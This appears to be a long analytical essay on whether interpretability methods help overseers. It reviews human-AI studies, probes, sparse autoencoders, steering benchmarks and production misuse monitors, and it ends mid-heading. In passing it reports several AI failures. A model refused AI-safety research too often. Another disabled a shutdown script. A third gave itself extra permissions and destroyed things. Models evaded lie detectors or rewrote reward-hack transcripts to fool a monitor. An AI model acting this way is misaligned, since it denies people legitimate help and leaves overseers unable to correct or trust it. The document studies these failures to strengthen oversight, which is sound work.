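In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the rest. The AI was a classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Its explanation was a heatmap that coloured the ten words with the largest weights. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

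| What participants saw with each review | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The AI's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (The AI alone) | 87% |

The heatmap raised people's accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the label alone. But telling people how accurate the AI was, with no explanation, raised it at least as much, and copying every label would have been more accurate than any group's average.

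The heatmap seems to have worked by making people follow the AI more often, not by helping them spot its mistakes. Participants who saw it followed the AI on 78.7% of reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time, so someone who followed it on that share of reviews, chosen at random, would be right on 87% of those and 13% of the rest, or about 71% overall. The participants were right on 72.5%. A heatmap of randomly chosen words also made people follow the AI more often than the label alone did (73.4% of the time). When Lai and Tan showed the real heatmap without the label, accuracy rose only slightly above 51.1%, which would be surprising if the colours helped people read the reviews better.

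When an AI is much more accurate than a person, the person does better just by following its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI had this advantage in nearly all the earlier experiments where explanations had seemed to help. One of their examples is the house-price experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its workings. By Bansal and colleagues' tabulation, the model's help cut people's average error from $331,000 to $232,000, but the model alone was off by only $200,000 on average.

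Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each condition had about 100 people. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence in each answer, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted phrases that supported either the AI's answer or both possible answers. An algorithm chose the highlights for some groups, and a person chose them for others. For the LSAT questions, the explanation was a written argument of a sentence or two.

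On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer resulted in 88% accuracy. None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly more than the confidence score did on any of the three tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and LSAT questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. This is over-reliance, in which people accept a wrong answer they might otherwise have rejected. On book reviews, explanations instead improved performance on the AI's mistakes by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence, perhaps because most people could recognise those mistakes on their own and had learned to be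 wary.

Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance on the AI by showing participants explanations for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer, and this method does not warn people about mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

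### How much people already knew

Guo and colleagues reanalysed both experiments to find out why explanations helped in one but not the other. They scored each decision 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so a value of 0.10 means ten more right answers in every hundred.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
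| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four types | 0.00 to 0.01 | All within −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four types | −0.02 to 0.00 | All within −0.03 to 0.01 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much people could already do without explanations. In the deception task, participants' decisions before any explanation captured only about a fifth of what an ideal reasoner could have gained from the reviews. The real heatmap and the similar reviews could each have supplied between a quarter and two fifths of the value participants had missed. In the sentiment task, people's own decisions already reflected nearly all the useful information in the explanations. The one exception was highlighting the words behind the AI's answer on book reviews.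 Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the poor result, and recommend first testing a sample of people without explanations.

This account explains how much room there was for accuracy to improve, but not why it improved. Random highlighting carries no information about whether a review is genuine, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from it. Yet it raised accuracy by 0.07, most of the 0.10 gain from the real heatmap. The remaining difference of about 0.03, which could reflect the information in the real heatmap, is smaller than the uncertainty in the two estimates. The gain more likely came from the extra compliance that Lai and Tan measured, which raised accuracy because the AI was usually right. The same compliance would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been wrong more often than right.

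Poor performance without an explanation doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help. Guo and colleagues also simulated a decision about whether to send a patient for a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. They used blood tests as the indicator of whether the patient had heart trouble, and a simple rule to infer the human decisions from radiologists' reports. An ideal reasoner with the patient's data could gain about 0.12 in payoff over the prior alone, and about the same over the inferred decisions. None of the four kinds of explanation tested, which included LIME and SHAP, provided much of that gain. No clinician saw these explanations, so the result concerns only the information in them, not how doctors would react.

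An experimenter therefore needs to check separately whether people have missed something and whether the explanation contains it. If scores then rise, the experimenter can find out how much of the rise is compliance by comparing them with the scores of a group given a meaningless explanation. Lai and Tan included such a group, and without it the heatmap would have looked like a success for interpretability.

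### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Guo and colleagues describe these as 370 studies, but one experiment can produce several effect sizes. Each effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, which puts different tasks on one scale. On this scale, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

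The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still lower than the AI's own score.

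Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the auditors with the most to gain from an interpretability tool, those who could not find a hidden flaw on their own, may also be the least able to tell when the tool is wrong.

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

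This time, experiments in which the AI explained itself did show larger gains over people working alone. This is the broadest recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of factors they examined. They also compared different experiments, so those with explanations may have shown larger gains for some other reason. Even if the explanations were responsible, they may have worked as they did with the hotel reviews, by persuading people to follow an AI that was better than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues report the link only for gains over people alone, not for the comparison with whichever was better, the person or the AI.

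### Feeling informed and deciding better

People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it makes them more accurate. In the beer-review task, 70% of participants who saw explanations written by a person and adapted to the AI's confidence called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, but the more highly rated explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate.

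Bansal and colleagues also asked participants to describe how they had used the AI, and analysed 409 of the answers. Only 17 people mentioned using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 mentioned using the highlights to skim the review. Faster reading could help someone with thousands of transcripts to read, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

Simple numbers can mislead people too. Lai and Tan falsely told one group that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a choice between two answers. These participants still followed the AI more often than people who were given no accuracy figure. When the statement added that the AI was right 5 times out of 10, people followed it about 10% less often, which made them statistically indistinguishable from the group with no figure. A reviewer who reads that a probe is "70% accurate" may likewise trust it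 more than the number justifies, and reporting how many models it got wrong might be safer.

Technical training may not be enough to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when considering them for deployment. But that research asked people to rate their own trust and did not measure how good their decisions were.

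*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* treats interpretability as something researchers can measure only through its effects on what people do. The paper examines three effects separately: whether people can predict what the model will do, how far they depart from its predictions, and whether they notice its errors. An explanation could help people predict the model without helping them notice its errors, and noticing errors matters most to an overseer looking for a defect.

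### Finding a fault in a model

A model can score well for the wrong reason. For example, a model that detects disease in X-rays may have learned to recognise a mark that one hospital prints on its images, because that hospital treats the sickest patients. The link between the mark and disease is a spurious correlation, and the model will fail at hospitals that don't print the mark. Finding a spurious correlation is harder than judging a single prediction, because the investigator does not know what to look for.

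Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted signals of this kind in training data so that they knew which models relied on them. They measured how reliably three kinds of explanation revealed this reliance: feature attribution, scores for human-chosen concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially if the signal was hard to see, like a blurred background. Feature attribution also falsely indicated that sound models relied on such signals.

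For a release reviewer, a method with both weaknesses is much like detector B, or possibly worse. It is more useful to an investigator who already suspects a particular signal, but that investigator could also test the suspicion directly by adding the signal to some inputs and checking whether the predictions change. To be worth using, the explanation would have to improve on that test.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism. It argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing methods of any type on that task. The score rates the method but does not show whether a person looking at the explanations would notice the correlation.

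Explanations have sometimes helped people notice a model's errors. Bansal and colleagues describe a medical model whose structure gave doctors a global explanation, showing how each factor affected its predictions for all patients. The doctors grew suspicious because the model had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and they knew enough medicine to find that absurd. An auditor has no comparable knowledge of what the inside of a healthy language model should look like.

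A more recent study let technical specialists test an explanation as well as read it. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers as they investigated CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A sparse autoencoder had split the model's activations into components, and an online tool listed those that contributed most to a prediction. Participants first worked with this list alone. They then got sliders that could set a component anywhere from off to double its original strength, and could watch the prediction change.

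The eight participants had two faults to find. In one, a word written across an image made the model misclassify it. In the other, changing the person in a picture from a man to a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Seven participants recognised the first fault, and all eight recognised the second. Everyone corrected the predictions with the sliders, taking an average of about two attempts on the first task and about one and a half on the second.

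The sliders also seem to have changed why people trusted the explanations. Before using them, two participants expressed strong trust, based on how plausible the explanation looked. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded, which is a better reason because the model might have responded differently. Five participants pointed out, without being asked, that their tests had limits. One wondered whether the components were independent.

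However, the study cannot show that the tool improved participants' decisions. It had no comparison group, and every participant used the list before the sliders, so some of the change could come from practice. Both faults were visible in the images, and one participant asked for a problem that people couldn't have solved by themselves. The tool also displayed the correct label, so participants could keep moving sliders until the prediction matched it. One participant corrected the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or the component responsible. Three participants warned that correcting single predictions does not show that the correction will hold more widely. A developer would need to know whether it does before changing the model.

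Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had measured what people gain from steering. One asked 12 people mainly about the usability of a tool for exploring concepts in language models. In the other, 190 people rated the emotional intensity and clarity of text from a steered model. Neither examined whether steering led to better decisions.

### From online workers to specialists

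Most of the evidence about accuracy comes from people who did a short online task for a few dollars, and an AI auditor may behave differently. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, online workers benefited less from AI than other people did. The later result suggests that experiments with online workers could underestimate how much specialists gain from an AI's help, but it doesn't show whether specialists make better use of explanations.

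The difference in what people are trying to find out is probably more important. Lai and Tan's participants were judging a review that they could read in full, whereas an auditor is judging the model, whose activations may contain information that no transcript does. Highlighted words did not beat a confidence score, but that is no evidence that a probe cannot help an auditor. The result is better evidence about loan officers and doctors, who use explanations of single predictions much as the participants did.

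Over-reliance may well be worse among overseers than among participants in these experiments. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned after every answer whether it was right, so they had a chance to notice when the AI was misleading them. A release reviewer may wait months to learn that a model had a defect, or never learn that a model they blocked was sound. The participants could also compare a highlighted phrase with the rest of the text, whereas an overseer who reads that a feature represents "being tested" has no simple way to check that label. On the other hand, a professional team has more time, several methods to compare and colleagues who can object. No experiment described here measures which of these influences is stronger.

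The effect sizes are therefore a poor basis for predicting how interpretability will affect overseers of language models. Guo and colleagues' simulated audit of language models doesn't solve this problem, because another language model played the auditors. The designs of the older experiments are more useful. A new experiment could split auditors into three groups. One would see only transcripts, another would also see SAE features with their labels, and a third would see features with shuffled labels. If the groups with real and shuffled labels became equally confident and equally accurate, the labels would only be reassuring people.

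Bansal and colleagues also suggest showing people the AI's answer only after they have given their own. A reviewer could likewise record a provisional decision before opening the interpretability results. This would make it harder to accept an explanation unthinkingly, and it would leave a record of how often the results changed the decision. Bansal and colleagues warn that the extra independence takes more time, which reviewers are often short of.

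### Whether participants knew how they would be scored

Another objection to this literature is that many experiments never told participants how their answers would be scored. In the hotel-review task, a participant who thinks it is worse to accuse an honest customer than to miss a fake may sensibly answer "genuine" even when they think a review is 60% likely to be deceptive. If the review is fake, a researcher who counts right answers will record a mistake and may blame the explanation or the participant's psychology. But without a stated scoring rule, the task was not a well-defined decision problem, so the answer may not have been a mistake.

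The two experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed are better than this objection suggests, but both have problems. Lai and Tan paid a bonus for each right answer, but the people who saw only the AI's label did not know how accurate it was, so they had no good way to decide how often to follow it. They got 61.9% of answers right, and the heatmap's ten-point gain is measured from that score. People who saw the heatmap did no better than those who knew the AI's accuracy.

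Bansal and colleagues told participants at the start that, for the reviews, they would earn 5 cents for each right answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95%. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so anyone who always followed it would earn $2.10 and no bonus. The researchers wanted the scheme to make people try to beat the AI, but it also rewarded gambling, because someone with 45 right answers would earn 55 cents for one more instead of 5. The reanalysis counts every right answer equally, so a participant who took a risk to win the bonus could appear to be using the explanation badly.

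The payoffs in oversight are even less equal. If one model in ten is flawed and the payoffs are those of the release example, holding back every model is the best choice without further evidence, yet an auditor who did so would score only 10% on accuracy. Experimenters would therefore have to tell auditors the payoffs and the share of flawed models.

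## Developers deciding what to change in a model

A developer can change the model and measure the result, so it often doesn't have to rely on how people interpret an explanation. But developers also have the strongest alternatives to interpretability of any overseer, and interpretability methods have to improve on them. A developer can rewrite a prompt, add training examples, fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset) or use a second model to monitor the first.

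### What to fix in the training data

When a model misbehaves, a developer can use influence functions to rank the training examples that may have caused the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues cite two cases in which researchers acted on such a ranking. Koh and Liang used one in 2017 to find mislabelled examples and improve a model's accuracy. In 2025, Agia and colleagues found which demonstrations had made a robot worse at its task, and reached state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original training data. However, a robot's control system is much cheaper to retrain than a leading language model, and developers can't tell from the ranking what the robot had learned from the bad demonstrations.

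Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reveal accidental patterns in a dataset. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests, using harmful examples from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The SAE features that the classifiers relied on showed that the two collections differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A classifier could have scored well by checking the punctuation, so the researchers made the formatting uniform. A simple probe trained on the cleaned data recognised harmful requests from other collections almost perfectly, so it was unlikely to be relying on punctuation alone.

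This finding about internals did lead to a changed training set, but for a small classifier rather than the language model. Smith and colleagues also thought they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, support that view. They first thought SAEs were promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simple methods that did not use SAEs.

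Experiments on behaviour can also show a developer what to fix. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company dealt with Claude Mythos Preview's excessive refusals to help with AI safety research. Staff showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts caused refusals. They then corrected an imbalance between existing datasets, without training on any AI safety research data. The account mentions no evidence from inside the model, and varying the prompts seems to have been enough to identify the problem.

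Internal methods may be more useful when the developer cannot change the data. For example, every training task might contain hints that let a capable model notice it is in training, and the developer may have no realistic way to remove them all. The Google DeepMind interpretability team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang addressed this problem without changing the training data. They identified the part of the activations that represented an unwanted concept and removed it during fine-tuning, so that the model could not rely on the concept to fit the data. The method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.

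Developers may rarely need interpretability to remove an unwanted cue from a model. In a discussion of Smith and colleagues' results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks recalled an experiment on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to use gender as a cue. His team switched off the classifier's gender-related features without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected, but argued that almost no other method could work where such labels are unavailable. Another participant doubted that developers would lack such labels if they put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

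### How to alter a behaviour

Developers can sometimes find the cause of a behaviour by reading what the model writes. In an example from *A Pragmatic Vision*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that the machine would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Methods that examine activations were expensive to run on such a large model, so the researchers started with its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so an internal explanation would have added nothing to their decision about what to change.

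*AxBench* is the main benchmark for comparing ways to alter a model's behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge into their answers to unrelated instructions, using 500 concepts for each test setting. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on three scales: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one pulls it down. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any scale gives zero overall.

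Wu and colleagues also tested how well methods detect a concept in a text. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
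| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best way to change what the models wrote, and its lead over the internal methods was larger on the bigger model. Fine-tuning came next. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was the only internal method that came close to either.

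The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst steering methods. A direction that detects a concept may therefore be useless for adding it. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples likewise made detection much better and steering slightly worse. A developer with a good probe for deception cannot assume that steering with the probe's direction will make the model more honest.

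AxBench may be unfair to SAEs because it relied on automatically generated labels, many of which described particular words instead of broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active mostly on posts with that tag, and kept the best 50 matches for each site. With these features, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's score for LoRA and far above the original SAE result.

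That comparison probably makes the SAEs look better than they should. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, while the SAEs were tested on a new and apparently easier set, on which prompting also scored higher than before. Prompting still did better than SAE steering overall, although the two were now almost equal at including the concept, which suggests that steering did more damage to fluency or to following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of controlled damage, more useful for checking whether a feature's label is right than for use in production.

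AxBench measures whether a method can add a topic, whereas developers more often want to remove a fault. Users can also sometimes persuade a model to ignore its prompted instructions, a weakness that AxBench does not measure. Steering may work better where a prompt would defeat the purpose, such as when a developer does not want a model to suspect that it is being tested before release. For most changes, though, AxBench's results support trying a prompt first and fine-tuning second.

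### Choosing between probes and sparse autoencoders

A monitor only has to recognise something, not change the model, and internal methods were good at recognition in AxBench. Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs would be better than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests, especially unfamiliar ones. They expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to ignore superficial patterns and so work better on new data. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, some of which used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) not found in the training data.

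The results were the opposite of what they had expected. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar data. A classifier based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, so the SAE was probably discarding relevant information.

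Marks objected that this was not a fair test of SAEs. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers that depend on few concepts are more robust, so even a perfect SAE might not make a classifier generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that recognising harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. The reply matters more to a developer choosing a monitor, because the probe worked better whatever the reason.

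SAEs could still be a useful addition if they caught what other classifiers missed. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by combining SAEs with standard methods, and found that no combination with SAEs consistently beat combinations without them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

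Google DeepMind's team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to other subjects, including what changes inside a model during training and how reasoning models work. By late 2025, it was choosing projects by whether they made progress on concrete safety tasks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team still uses SAEs for discovery, when nobody knows what to look for. For instance, researchers studying why models invent facts found features that were active only for people or things the model knew about. Strengthening or weakening these features could make a model invent an answer it would otherwise have declined to give, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. For studying a specific concept, *A Pragmatic Vision* recommends building a dataset rather than using an SAE.

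Even when developers use SAEs for discovery, finding no feature for deception gives them little reason to conclude that the model does not represent it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The SAEs explained 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features.

### Running a monitor in production

Developers usually monitor for harmful requests with another language model, which reads and evaluates each conversation. If that model is as capable as the one it monitors, it can double the compute needed for every answer. A probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations the main model has already computed. Unlike in the other two decisions, the interpretability method here takes less compute than the alternative, and the developer needs to know how much accuracy they would lose by using it.

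In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to look for such requests. Their combined score gave the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Attacks are rare, so even a low false alarm rate on ordinary traffic affects many users.

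| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks spread over several turns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
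| Probe the team selected | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The simple probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens (words or parts of words). If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contain the attack, they make up only one part in 9,000 of the average. Taking the highest-scoring token instead causes false alarms, since a long prompt offers many chances for a harmless token to score highly. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team's selected probe averages the scores within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It works on long prompts after training only on short ones, which avoids the 22 times higher expense of training on long prompts.

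Other changes in the input still cause errors. When another model rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed fewer than Gemini did, 2.4% compared with 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A developer can combine a probe and a language model in a cascade. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones to the language model. A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

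A second stage helps when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In a million short prompts, the selected probe would flag about 91 of the 100 attacks and about 7,000 harmless prompts. Refusing every flagged prompt would block about 77 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped, but the flagged prompts are few enough for a language model to reread.

Anthropic has built a similar system to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a specially trained version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. When they ran it on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of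 traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The probe's clearest benefit was a reduction in computing power. An earlier two-stage system that used a small language model in place of the probe needed 27.8% as much as Anthropic's previous safeguards, while the version with the probe needed 3.5%. Without the probe, the developer would have had to use about eight times as much computing power or monitor less.

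The evidence that the new system also stops more attacks is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability. At the earlier two-stage system's rate, they would have found between one and two, so the difference could easily be chance. A test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts gives a better reason to expect some gain. In that test, the probe's errors overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's errors than another language model's did. Combining the probe with Haiku stopped more attacks than either did alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

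Marks would not count any of this as a success for interpretability, because a probe that only classifies does not help anyone understand the model. This objection matters for judging the field, but not to a developer who has to pay for the monitor.

### Whether to train against the signal

A developer with a probe that detects deception could penalise the model during training whenever the probe fires. Training would favour any change that lowers the probe's score. The model might become more honest, or it might go on deceiving in a way that the probe no longer detects. The score falls in both cases, so the probe can no longer show which happened.

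The release example shows roughly what the developer would lose. With a 10% chance of a defect, detector A was worth 0.41 per model. If training against the detector makes it useless, the reviewer has to decide without it, and releasing every model has an expected value of 1 − 21*p* per model, where *p* is the chance of a defect. That reaches 0.41 only if training has cut *p* from 10% to about 2.8%. If training only halves *p* to 5%, the reviewer should hold every model, for a value of zero, even though the models are better than before. The reviewer also needs other evidence of how far the risk has fallen.

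Training a model with a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this by letting a lie detector influence which answers training rewarded. When the model learned by trying out its own answers, it could end up evading the detector and deceiving in more than 85% of cases. It became honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training kept the model close enough to its starting point. When the model learned from fixed pairs of answers instead, it deceived in less than 25% of cases at realistic detection rates, probably because a model that never tries new answers has fewer chances to discover what the detector misses.

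Anthropic's stated policy is to keep such signals out of training. According to the *Alignment Risk Update*, the company does not train directly against its alignment audits or its monitors of training and deployed models. Nor does it train against monitors that read activations or the model's written reasoning, with two exceptions. First, some fine-tuning examples came from earlier models' transcripts and had been screened by filters that could read the reasoning. Second, an error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). These episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and maths problems.

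Both exceptions concern written reasoning, so they do not directly compromise a probe, but they may have weakened the evidence a developer gets from reading transcripts. Anthropic is unsure how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason in ways readers can't see or to keep secrets. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

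A developer has to act on some of what its audits find, so Anthropic uses separate data to find, study and fix a problem. The audits and monitors serve as the final test. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to tune possible fixes. The training examples come from a third source that differs from both the audits and the evaluation. If the fix also improves audit results, the model has probably learned something more general than how to pass one test.

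Early internal use of Mythos Preview showed that the model sometimes gave itself extra permissions or destroyed things while working around an obstacle. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. It deliberately made the tasks different from the evaluations and did not adjust them to improve evaluation scores. The tasks did not reward the model for finishing the job, because such a reward might have encouraged it to misbehave more discreetly. Anthropic has chosen not to try to fix some other problems, such as models reporting suspected wrongdoing on their own initiative, until it understands the cause better.

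The separation reduces, but does not remove, the risk of spoiling a test. If a developer tries ten fixes and keeps the one with the best audit results, the developer has selected for passing the audit, even without training on it. Anthropic acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting a model in response to evaluations can have this effect.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests how quickly a monitor can fail under such pressure. Staff took transcripts of reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the training monitor, which reads text, would be less likely to notice. After one attempt, the monitor still detected every transcript often enough to raise a serious alert. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below that level. Anthropic considers the test harsher than its real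 training because it does not train against the monitor. A developer that did would give the model many more than 50 attempts.

A developer that still wants to train on a probe could hold back a second probe as a test. The two would need to fail in different ways, but probes trained on the same examples and layers may well fail together. A safer check would use different evidence, such as planting a known deceptive behaviour in a copy of the model before training and testing afterwards whether it is gone.

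## Auditors deciding whether something is hidden

An auditor searching for a hidden flaw has to decide where to look, whether the evidence confirms a suspicion, and whether a search that found nothing was good enough to report. A tool can help with one of these decisions and be useless for the others.

A tool that suggests where to look can be useful even if most of its suggestions are wrong. If it proposes ten causes for a strange behaviour and only one is right, an auditor who can check each in an hour may still save days. To confirm a suspicion, the auditor needs evidence that would have come out differently if the suspicion were wrong, such as the effect of changing the prompt. How strongly a clean report suggests that nothing is hidden depends on the detection rate, the share of flawed models in which the same search would have found the flaw.

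Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden flaw, as in the release example, and that an audit never raises a false alarm but finds only 15% of flaws. Of every thousand models, the audit finds flaws in 15, which settles the decision for those models. It passes the other 985, of which 85 are flawed. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8.6%. The audit would have to find more than 55% of flaws for a clean report to lower that chance below 4.8%, the point at which release becomes worthwhile.

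### Games with a planted flaw

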